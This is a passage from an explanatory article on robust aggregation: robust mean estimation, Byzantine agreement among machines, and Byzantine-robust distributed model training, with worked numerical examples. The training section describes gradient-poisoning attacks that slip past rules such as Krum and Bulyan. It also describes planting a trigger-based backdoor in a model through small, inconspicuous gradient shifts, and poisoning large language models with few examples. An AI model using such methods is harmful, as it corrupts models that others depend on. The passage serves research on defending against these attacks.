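For the 40 judges this is 0.9 × 2 + 0 + 0.09 × 8 = 2.52. Stability keeps the honest variance from being much below 1, and the corrupted variance can't be negative, so if the total is at most 1 + e, g can't be large. Neither can αg, the distance the corrupted inputs move the average. The error is therefore at most of order β + √(αe). The filter stops when e is of order β²/α, which leaves an error of order β.

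The error floor is therefore the smallest β for which honest samples are stable, and it doesn't depend on the dimension:

| Honest inputs | Floor | At α = 1%, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance σ² in every direction | σα√(log(1/α)) | 0.021σ |
| Sub-exponential, variance σ² in every direction | σα log(1/α) | 0.046σ |
| Finite fourth moment, variance σ² in every direction | σα^(3/4) | 0.032σ |
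| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√α | 0.10σ |

The number of inputs needed still grows with the dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sample is likely to be stable if it has d/α² inputs in the sub-Gaussian case, or d/α when only the variance is bounded. With 100 coordinates and α = 10%, that means 10,000 and 1,000 inputs. With five criteria it means 500 and 50, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for a panel of nine judges.

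The same argument covers heavy tails. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in their work on stability that a sample from any distribution with finite variances very probably contains a large stable subset. The filter can treat the few honest inputs outside it as if they were corrupted. Their best result combines the filter with median-of-means. It first averages the inputs in blocks, with the number of blocks proportional to αn + log(1/δ), and then filters the block averages. The error is of order

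√(V/n) + √(λ log(1/δ)/n) + √(λα),

which is the best possible for distributions with finite variances, and the method takes polynomial time even under adversarial contamination. Filtering the inputs directly, without blocks, adds a factor of at most √(log d) to the first term, which is about 2 for 100 coordinates.

Kamath's September 2025 survey organises the whole field around this connection. The solutions for corruption and for heavy tails both look for a point that is central in every direction. For corruption, the variance around the point must be small after some inputs are down-weighted, and for heavy tails, few block averages can lie far from it. An algorithm can check both conditions efficiently, at least approximately, which is not true of Tukey's depth.

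### What is possible but hard to compute

For Gaussian inputs, Tukey's median has a floor of order α, while the filter's is larger by a factor of √(log(1/α)). That factor is about 1.5 when α is 10% and 2.1 when it is 1%. If the adversary can only add inputs, a more elaborate filter removes the factor in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and Kane report that if the adversary can also delete inputs, any reduction in the factor takes more than polynomial time for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of chosen functions. Most known methods are of this type, but the result doesn't rule out a polynomial-time improvement by another kind of algorithm.

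Kamath also writes that, as of 2025, researchers were still studying how much an adversary gains from seeing the inputs or deleting some of them, and what fraction of corrupted inputs efficient methods can withstand. Many of the theorems assume only that α is below some small, unspecified constant.

The gap is larger when the honest variances are unknown. The filter could detect the four corrupted judges because the honest variance was known to be 2 in every direction. Without that knowledge, a variance of 2.52 along one diagonal and 1.80 along the other could be an honest difference. For distributions with finite higher moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that efficient algorithms can't reduce the error floor below order √α unless they know the covariance. With a finite fourth moment and α = 1%, the floor is then 0.1σ instead of about 0.03σ.

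Gaussian inputs are an exception, because their covariance determines their fourth moments. An algorithm can use this to improve a rough estimate of the covariance step by step, despite the corrupted inputs, and then estimate the mean. But the covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries, so the number of inputs needed grows with d² instead of d. For 100 coordinates and α = 10%, the algorithm needs on the order of a million inputs.

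## How can machines agree on a value when some of them lie?

So far, one trusted collector has received every input and applied the aggregation rule. Without a collector, each machine has to gather the inputs from the others and compute the estimate itself. A Byzantine machine can then send different values to different machines, so their estimates can differ even with a robust rule. Suppose three honest machines hold 6, 7 and 8, and a fourth sends 0 to one of them and 10 to another. Those two compute medians of 6.5 and 7.5.

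In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) considered redundant computers that must synchronise their clocks or settle on one sensor reading. They looked for a procedure that gives every honest machine the same list of values, with one entry for each machine. The entries for honest machines must be correct, but those for faulty machines can be anything. Every honest machine can then apply the same aggregation rule to the list and get the same result.

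*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) restated this as a story. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of them, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. Running the procedure once with each machine as commander produces the common list.

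### Why three machines are not enough

Three machines, A, B and C, can't solve the problem if one of them may be faulty. Suppose C sends its value to A and B, which then report to each other what they received. The table shows three possible cases.

| Faulty machine | C sends to A | C sends to B | B tells A that C sent | A tells B that C sent | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | A must record 6 |
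| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | B must record 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | A and B must record the same value |

When C is faulty, A receives the same messages as when B is faulty, so it must record 6. B receives the same messages as when A is faulty, so it must record 8, and the two honest machines disagree. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper contains a rigorous proof, which also shows that more rounds of messages don't help.

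The result extends to larger groups. If some procedure let 3f machines tolerate f liars, three machines could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Agreement therefore requires

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Nine machines can tolerate two liars, whereas a trusted collector with nine inputs can tolerate four.

### How four machines do it

If one of four machines lies, two rounds of messages are enough for the other three to agree. Each machine first sends its value to the others, then passes on the values it received. It then has three reports of every other machine's value, one direct and two relayed, and records the majority value. If all three reports differ, it records a default value agreed in advance.

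Suppose the honest machines hold 6, 7 and 8, and the liar sends them 0, 7 and 10. After the second round each honest machine has the reports 0, 7 and 10 about the liar. No value has a majority, so all three record the default. The liar can't change what they record about each other, because two of the three reports about an honest machine are always correct. Lamport and colleagues note that the median can replace the majority. With the median, all three record 7 for the liar, and their common list is 6, 7, 8 and 7.

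With f liars, the procedure takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. For nine machines and two liars, the version by Lamport and colleagues needs 8 + 8 × 7 + 8 × 7 × 6 = 400 messages to distribute one machine's value, or 3,600 for all nine.

### What signatures change

The argument against three machines depends on B being able to misreport what C sent. If C signs its messages and nobody can forge the signature, B can't invent an 8. If C itself signs both a 6 and an 8, A and B discover this when they exchange messages, and both record the default.

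With signatures, the machines can agree on a common list no matter how many of them lie. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, each machine adds its signature to a value before passing it on. If at most f machines lie, a value with f + 1 different signatures must have gone through at least one honest machine, which sent it to all the others.

But a liar can still sign a false value of its own, so an aggregation rule applied to the list needs an honest majority. This may explain why Lamport writes in his note on the 1980 paper that 2f + 1 machines are enough with signatures. Nine machines could tolerate four liars, as many as with a trusted collector.

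### Approximate agreement

For clocks and sensors, the machines may only need values that are close together. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gave a simpler procedure for this. It has to meet three requirements:

- **Agreement:** the final values of any two honest machines differ by at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance. Exact agreement means ε = 0.
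- **Validity:** every honest machine's final value lies within the range of the honest machines' starting values.
- **Termination:** every honest machine eventually stops and gives a final value.

In each round, every machine sends its current value to all the others. It then sorts the values it has, including its own, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest to get its new value. In the example with honest values of 6, 7 and 8, one round works as follows:

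| Honest machine's value | Liar sends | Sorted values | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7, 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7, 8 | 7.5 |

The spread of the honest values falls from 2 to 1. Validity follows from the rank-counting argument used for the trimmed mean, because at most f values come from liars.

When f is larger than 1, Dolev and colleagues average only the smallest remaining value and every f-th one after it, which guarantees that the spread shrinks faster than if they averaged all the remaining values. With seven machines and two liars, averaging all three remaining values could leave two thirds of the original spread, while averaging only the lowest and highest leaves at most half. Their method at least halves the spread in every round whenever n ≥ 3f + 1. With nine machines and two liars, it reduces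 the spread to a third or less.

Each machine calculates how many rounds to run from the range of values it receives in the first round. If each round halves the spread, reducing it from 2 to 0.01 takes eight rounds. In the example, the machine that received 7 from the liar calculates that it needs eight rounds. The machine that received 0 gets ten and the one that received 10 gets nine, because those values widened their ranges. A machine that stops early sends its final value to the others, which use it in their remaining rounds.

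A liar can prolong the procedure by sending an enormous value in the first round, and Dolev and colleagues concede that the delay has no limit. If values must lie between 0 and 10, machines can reject anything outside that range, and ten rounds of halving are always enough to agree within 0.01. Nine machines with two liars need at most seven rounds and fewer than 600 messages, compared with 3,600 messages for exact agreement.

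Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of machines needed. Lamport and colleagues prove this by supposing that three generals could agree on an attack time to within ten minutes despite one traitor. A commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who gets a time up to 1:10 attacks, and one who gets 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant who gets a time in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. This would solve the original problem with three generals, which is impossible.

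### When messages can take any amount of time

These procedures assume that a machine can detect a missing message, usually because a time limit has passed. In an asynchronous network, delays have no limit, so the other machines can't distinguish a stopped machine from a slow one.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee exact agreement in a network with no limit on message delays if even one machine might stop. This holds even when the machines only have to choose between 0 and 1, none of them lies, and every message to a working machine eventually arrives.

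The proof constructs a run in which nobody ever decides. It calls a situation bivalent if both decisions are still possible, and it has two steps:

1. Some starting situation is bivalent. If none were, one could change the machines' starting values one at a time until the outcome switched from 0 to 1. At the switch, the outcome would depend on a single machine's value. But if that machine stayed silent, the others couldn't tell which value it had, so they would decide the same way in both cases.
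2. From any bivalent situation, and for any message waiting to arrive, some order of events delivers the message and leads to another bivalent situation.

Repeating the second step delivers every message, but the machines never reach a decision. The procedure fails even though no machine stops in this run, because it has to allow for the possibility that one might.

Designers can avoid the result by assuming some limit on delays, or by letting the machines make random choices so that they finish with probability 1. The proof shows that messages can always be ordered to postpone the event that would settle the outcome as 0 or 1. Approximate agreement also avoids the result because it lets final values differ slightly, so no single message has to be decisive. The machines can run a fixed number of rounds and stop.

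Dolev and colleagues' asynchronous version has each machine wait for only n − f values per round, because the other f may never arrive. Two honest machines can then hold lists that differ in up to 2f values, f from liars and f from slow honest machines. The procedure therefore needs n ≥ 5f + 1, so nine machines tolerate only one liar. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) credits Abraham, Amit and Dolev with a later procedure that needs only n ≥ 3f + 1.

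Failure to finish is also a practical problem. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports tests in which groups of language-model agents stalled far more often than they settled on a corrupted value.

### Agreeing on a list of numbers

When the inputs are vectors, running the procedure on each coordinate separately can break validity, just as a coordinate-wise median can resemble none of the inputs. In an example by Vaidya and Garg, three honest machines each hold probabilities that add up to 1, but one lying machine could lead them to agree on values that add up to only 1/2.

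Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In d dimensions, exact agreement with reliable timing then needs

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1),

and approximate agreement in an asynchronous network needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1.

The dimension matters because any f machines might be the liars. Suppose four machines hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the corners of a tetrahedron, and one may be lying. Since it could be any of them, the result must be in every triangle formed by three of the points. These triangles are the faces of the tetrahedron, and no point is on all four.

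With enough machines, a suitable point always exists. Helge Tverberg proved that any (d + 1)f + 1 points can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing f inputs leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point stays in the hull of the remaining inputs. Once the machines have the same list of inputs, they can find a suitable point by linear programming, which is practical when f is small.

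Under this rule, nine judges can tolerate one liar if they score five criteria, but none if they score eight or more. Training a model with a million parameters would require more than a million machines to tolerate one liar, so methods for training models on many machines offer only a weaker guarantee.

### Networks with missing links

Many machines can communicate only with their neighbours. Lamport and colleagues show that machines using signed messages can agree whenever the honest ones form a connected network. Without signatures, agreement depends on both the number of links and their arrangement.

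*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a version of approximate agreement in which no machine needs to know the layout of the whole network. Each machine drops the F largest and F smallest of its neighbours' values and averages the rest with its own. F is the largest number of lying neighbours that any honest machine has.

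This can fail in a well-connected network even when nobody lies. Suppose ten machines form two groups of five, and each machine is linked to the other four in its group and to one machine in the other group. Disconnecting this network would require removing at least five machines. Now suppose every machine in one group holds 6, every machine in the other holds 8, and F is 1. Each machine receives a single value from the other group and drops it as extreme, so both groups keep their values forever.

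A stronger condition rules out such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of machines, at least one group contains a machine with r or more neighbours outside its group. The ten-machine network is only 1-robust. If a network is (2F + 1)-robust, trimming leads the honest machines to a common value within the range of their starting values.

This is because either the group of honest machines with the highest values or the group with the lowest has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. At most F of these neighbours lie, so at least F + 1 hold honest values closer to the opposite end. Trimming removes at most F values from that end, so at least one of these honest values remains and moves the machine away from its extreme.

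The margin can't be smaller in general. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that, for every F, some 2F-robust network fails to reach agreement. A weaker condition is enough if the whole network has at most F liars and each must send the same value to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition for that case, called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, which also depends on how many machines have enough outside neighbours.

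Checking whether a given network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no fast method is likely to work for all large networks. But Zhang and colleagues found that large random networks become r-robust at about the same density of links at which they become r-connected. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to design robust networks with the fewest links. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt trimming and r-robust networks to language-model agents. For vectors on incomplete networks, *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions, but there is a gap between them.

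### Agreement is not accuracy

Validity keeps the result within the honest range, but a liar can still influence where in that range it falls. If the liar in the four-machine example sends 0 to everyone, all three honest machines move to 6.5 in one round. If it sends 10 to everyone, they move to 7.5. Both outcomes satisfy every requirement, although the honest average is 7.

Adding honest machines weakens the validity guarantee, because the range of honest inputs widens. For Gaussian inputs, the average distance between the lowest and highest value is about 3σ with nine machines and more than 6σ with 900, while the random error of an average falls from 0.33σ to 0.03σ. Machines that agree on a common list of inputs can apply a median or trimmed mean to it and be as accurate as a trusted collector using the same rule, but only under the same assumptions about the honest inputs.

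Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and that agreement only ensures every processor uses the same reading. If the true value is 4, honest machines that start with 6, 7 and 8 can satisfy agreement, validity and termination and still be wrong by at least two points.

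## How is corruption handled when many machines train one model?

Training a large model takes more computation than one machine can do in a reasonable time, so many machines share the work. A central server stores the model's parameters, a vector θ of d numbers, and repeats three steps:

1. It sends θ to all n machines.
2. Each machine computes a gradient from a sample of its training data. The gradient is a vector that shows how the model's loss, a measure of its errors, would change if each parameter increased slightly.
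3. The server combines the gradients into one vector R and changes the parameters to θ − γR, where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step.

The server normally averages the machines' gradients to estimate the true gradient, which is a mean, and it does this thousands of times in a row. Because one trusted server receives every gradient, the machines don't have to agree among themselves.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single corrupted machine can make the average gradient equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other gradients, where n is the total number of machines. For example, four honest machines might send (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), whose average is (3, 1.75). If a fifth sends (−20, −10), the average becomes (−1.6, −0.6), and the server moves the parameters in the wrong direction. The published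 version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as possible causes of corruption, besides deliberate attacks. The machines could repeat each other's calculations to catch such errors, but that would cancel the benefit of sharing the work.

### The first robust rules

A simple alternative to averaging is to use the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one corrupted machine but not two. One of them can send a vector so distant that it moves the mean of all the gradients far from the correct ones, and the other can send that mean, which is then selected because it has the smallest total.

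Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores the most distant gradients. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It works as follows:

1. For each gradient, calculate the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the gradient's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score as R.

With five machines and f = 1, each score is the sum of two distances:

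| Gradient | Squared distances to the others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 8, 605 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 1, 1, 5, 650 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 1, 2, 2, 673 | 3 |
| (4, 3) | 2, 5, 8, 745 | 7 |
| (−20, −10) | 605, 650, 673, 745 | 1,255 |

Krum returns (3, 1), which is 0.75 away from the honest average. MultiKrum, a variant, averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it returns the honest average, (3, 1.75).

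Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2 and noise in the honest gradients that is small compared with the true gradient. With five machines and one corrupted, the true gradient must be longer than 4.2σ√d, or about 4,200σ for a model with a million parameters. Computing each gradient from more data reduces σ. But the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless the noise disappears too.

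Also in 2017, Yudong Chen, Lili Su and Jiaming Xu proposed grouping the machines into blocks, averaging the gradients within each block, and training on the geometric median of those averages. This method needs more than 2f blocks. In 2018, Dong Yin and colleagues studied the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. For the five gradients above, the median is (3, 1), and the trimmed mean is (2.67, 1.33) when the highest and lowest values in each coordinate are dropped.

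El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault pointed out in 2018 that an attacker can hide a large change to one parameter from Krum. In a model with a million parameters, two honest gradients are typically about 1,400σ apart. A corrupted gradient that matches the honest average in every coordinate but one can be wrong by almost 1,000σ in that coordinate and still be closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other.

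Their rule, Bulyan, therefore adds a check on each coordinate. *FedGraM* (2025) describes two stages:

1. Apply a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the gradient it favours to a selected set, until the set has n − 2f members.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version that keeps two fewer gradients at each stage. Both stages need an honest majority, so Bulyan tolerates fewer corrupted machines than the other rules:

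| Rule | Condition | Corrupted machines tolerated out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 3 |
| Geometric median of k block averages | k > 2f | 4 with one machine per block, 1 with three |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | n > 2f | 4 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |

### Small errors that add up

These rules screen for gradients that differ greatly from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can do serious harm without sending such gradients. The corrupted machines estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from their own data. They then all send the same vector, z standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate.

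The attacker chooses z so that a few honest values are likely to lie even further out. If 24 of 50 machines are corrupted, the attacker needs two honest values beyond the corrupted ones to form a majority of 26, and Baruch and colleagues' formula gives z = 1.75. The formula is slightly optimistic, because on average only about one of the 26 honest values lies that far out. But even if the corrupted value is not the median, the median is still among the largest honest values, so the result is badly biased.

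Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. If honest gradients have independent Gaussian noise, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². A corrupted gradient is about (1 + z²)dσ² from each honest one, which is the same distance when z = 1. The corrupted gradients are also identical, so the distances between them are zero, which lowers their scores. In the five-machine example, Krum gives a fifth gradient of (2.5, 1) a score of 0.5 and selects it, although it is further from the honest average than (3, 1) was.

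The error in a single step is small, but it points in the same direction every time. In the main experiment, 51 machines trained a network of about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 20% of the machines were corrupted and used z = 1. The accuracies below follow from the relative drops that Baruch and colleagues report:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
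| Average, no attack | 59.6% |
| Average | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 33% |
| Bulyan | 29% |
| Krum | 20% |

The plain average did best because averaging in the honest machines' vectors reduced the shift to about 0.2σ. It is still a poor defence because one machine can send an enormous vector.

Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a certain pattern. With 24% of the machines corrupted and z = 0.2, they trained the model to assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a particular class. This worked for 81 to 95% of the marked CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only four to eight percentage points. The models were small even for 2019, but the experiments showed that harmful gradients don't have to look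 unusual.

### Using each machine's history

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that no aggregation rule can fix this if the server ignores which machine sent which gradient in earlier rounds. For some loss functions with curvature c, the loss stays above its minimum by at least order ασ²/c, however long training lasts. The attacker can make the corrupted gradients look like ordinary noise in each round, and the server can't detect that the same machines always err in the same direction.

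Their repair is momentum, which was already common in training for other reasons. Instead of its latest gradient g_t, each machine sends a running average

m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_(t−1),

where β is between 0 and 1. Honest noise differs from round to round and partly cancels, while a persistent shift doesn't. If the true gradient changes slowly, β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of the honest vectors from σ to about 0.23σ, and β = 0.99 reduces it to 0.07σ. With β = 0.9, a shift of 1σ that was inconspicuous before is now more than four standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use a smaller shift, which does less harm.

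With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the true gradient after T steps is at most of order

√( (σ²/T)(1/n + α) ),

if all honest machines draw data from the same distribution. This goes to zero as T grows, so there is no permanent error. But training takes longer. With 25 machines of which five are corrupted, 1/n is 0.04 and α is 0.2, so reaching a given level takes about six times as many steps as without corruption, ignoring constants. More corruption also calls for a larger β and a smaller learning rate.

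The repair fails if different machines can be corrupted in each round, because a machine's history then doesn't show whether it is corrupted now. It also doesn't help a panel that scores each answer once. Acharya and colleagues note this difference between panels and training.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new rule called centred clipping. It subtracts the previous round's result v from each input x_i, shortens any difference longer than a threshold τ to length τ, and adds the average of all the differences to v. Like Huber's estimator, it limits how far any one input can move the result.

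The tests trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, of which five were corrupted for most attacks and 11 for one. Momentum generally helped all five rules compared. Clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and it came very close to training without attackers under the two attacks that keep corrupted values within the spread of the honest ones. The tests used only small networks, with as few as two runs per setting. They also had more corruption than the theorem for clipping covers, which is at most 10%, and the theorem has a constant of 4,000.

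### One number for a rule's robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a way to describe how well a rule estimates the honest average. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over S),

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The right-hand side is κ times the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. In the example with (−20, −10), Krum's squared error is 0.56 and the honest variance is 1.19, a ratio of 0.47. The smallest valid κ is the largest such ratio that any set of inputs can produce.

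No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose up to two of nine machines are corrupted, and seven send 0 while two send 1. If the seven are honest, their variance is 0, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the honest group could instead be the two machines that sent 1 and five of the others, with an average of 2/7 and a variance of 10/49. The rule still returns 0 because the inputs are the same, so its squared error is 4/49. The ratio of squared error to variance is then (4/49)/(10/49) = 0.4, which equals f/(n − 2f).

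Allouah and colleagues calculated κ for the main rules, leaving out numerical constants. In the table, r stands for f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | κ | With 4 of 17 machines corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.44 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.64 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.44 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | 2.09 |

When few machines are corrupted, r is close to 0, and so is the trimmed mean's κ. But κ stays near 1 for the other three rules, because they can differ from the average of skewed inputs even when no machine is corrupted.

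The coefficient matters because it limits how far training can go. If the server uses the true gradient g plus an error e, with a learning rate of 1/L, one step reduces the loss by at least (‖g‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L). Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change. Progress is therefore guaranteed only while the true gradient is longer than the error. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest machines' gradients when each uses all its data. The squared error is then at most κG², and Allouah and colleagues show that after T steps the server can select parameters at which

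‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

The second term shrinks to zero with more training, but the first remains as an error floor. If the machines compute gradients from random samples and use momentum, a similar bound holds on average, with a floor of order κG² and a remainder that shrinks like 1/√T. Both bounds concern only the average loss on honest data, so a model with a backdoor that barely changes this loss can still satisfy them.

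### When honest machines have different data

Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee a squared gradient below order (f/n)G², where f of the n machines are corrupted and G measures how much the honest machines' gradients differ. For 4 corrupted machines out of 17, that is about 0.24G², ignoring constants. The bound is zero if every machine has the same data, but hospitals that jointly train a model have different patients, and phones hold different users' messages. An honest machine with unusual data can then send the same gradient as a corrupted one.

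Acharya and colleagues write that differences among panel members have no direct analogue in research on distributed learning. Research on machines that hold different data addresses a similar problem, but it measures differences in gradients rather than in judgement.

An aggregation rule can ignore a legitimate minority even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by making each digit class half as common as the one before. They shuffled the data and divided it among 16 honest machines, each of which computed its gradient from one image per step. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data and supplied most of the gradients in a typical step. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy reached just 75% because the model learned only those two classes. Trimmed means and centred clipping did not have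 this limit.

Another paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced one remedy, called bucketing. As in median-of-means, the server averages the gradients in small random groups to reduce their spread, then applies a robust rule to the averages. With nine machines, two of them corrupted, groups of two leave at least three of the five averages uncorrupted, while groups of three can leave only one of three. The result also depends partly on chance, because the random grouping reduces the variance only on average.

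Allouah and colleagues' nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This avoids the random division. In the example with (−20, −10), all four honest gradients become (3, 1.75) and the corrupted one becomes (−3, −1.5). Krum or a median then returns exactly the average of the honest gradients.

Mixing doesn't always protect a minority. When the corrupted gradient is (2.5, 1), the average that Krum selects after mixing leaves out the honest (4, 3). The result, (2.63, 1.25), is 0.63 from the honest average, compared with 0.90 for Krum alone.

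If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing changes it to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

When κ is bounded, the new bound is of order f/n, which matches the lower limit on the error. But because of the factor 8, it can be smaller than κ only if fewer than one machine in nine is corrupted.

The main experiment tested mixing with 4 of 17 machines corrupted, a much larger share. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST for 800 steps, and the proportions of each digit varied widely between machines. All versions used momentum with β = 0.9. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks, with the accuracy under each attack averaged over five runs. Without corruption, accuracy was 98%.

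| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Momentum alone was not enough when the data differed between machines, and Krum did no better than guessing. Bucketing helped three of the rules but lowered the geometric median's worst result. Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, though this was still at least 19 points below training without corruption. These figures are somewhat high because they use each run's best test accuracy at any step, and a server can pick that step only if it has reliable test data of its own.

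### Theory and tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use (f, κ)-robustness as the standard definition. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ for which the rule meets that definition, and show that some bounds previously called tight are loose. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after its introduction. Practitioners had long preferred it to Krum because it did better in tests.

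With 4 of 17 machines corrupted, the bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1.6 and 8.4, and MultiKrum's between 1.8 and 5.3 when it averages 13 gradients. Because these ranges overlap, we can't yet tell from the bounds which rule has the better worst case at this size. Both ranges are well above 0.44, the lower limit for any rule.

Variance reduction, which corrects each new gradient using earlier ones, is another way besides momentum to reduce noise in the honest machines' gradients. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes a method from 2020 that combines it with the geometric median. The same work notes that when only some machines take part in each round, several existing guarantees require more participants than there are corrupted machines in the whole system. That is restrictive when a server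 contacts a few phones out of millions.

If the server picks only a few machines each round, corrupted machines are likely to form a majority eventually. When 10 of 100 machines are corrupted and the server picks five at random, the chance of a corrupted majority is about 0.7% per round, which is six or seven rounds in 1,000 on average. In those rounds, no rule that uses only that round's inputs can protect the result.

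Recent tests combine the older defences. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies them to Muon, a training method that processes whole matrices of momentum values at once. The server takes the geometric median of the machines' momentum vectors, first averaging them in pairs for image models but not for language models. The language tests use nine machines, two of them corrupted. In the main tests, the attacker sees the current honest messages. An additional test is harder because the attacker can also query the aggregation rule, and so can try out a message and adjust it before sending it.

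An attacker may not need to control a machine. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that corrupted gradients and corrupted training data can have equivalent effects, including when a single machine does all the training. They also cite evidence that a nearly constant number of corrupted examples can be enough to attack a large language model, so the fraction α needed for such an attack shrinks as the dataset grows. The guarantees for robust averaging limit the error in terms of α, but they don't rule out targeted changes to a model's behaviour.

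## What if panel members shade their scores instead of sending wild ones?

A judge with a stake in the result can bias it with a believable score, much as corrupted machines can bias training with gradients that stay within the spread of the honest ones. Every panel member may have such a stake. The guarantees so far assume that most inputs are honest, so they don't help when everyone exaggerates a little. Economists look for rules that give members no reason to misreport.

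Suppose each member has a preferred result t and likes other results less the further they lie from t on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. An aggregation rule F is strategyproof if no member can get a result they like better by reporting something other than t, whatever the others report. For a member who cares only about distance, this means

|F(t, others) − t| ≤ |F(s, others) − t| for every possible report s.

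The average fails this test. Suppose three judges want an answer to get 4, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all three report honestly, the average is 6.33. The judge who wants 9 can raise it to 6.67 by reporting 10. The judge who wants 4 then reports 0, lowering it to 5.33, and the judge who wants 6 reports 8, bringing it to 6. Now nobody can gain by changing their report, but all three reports are false.

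The median is 6 from the start. The judge who wants 9 can change it only by reporting less than 6, which lowers it, and the judge who wants 4 can change it only by reporting more than 6, which raises it.

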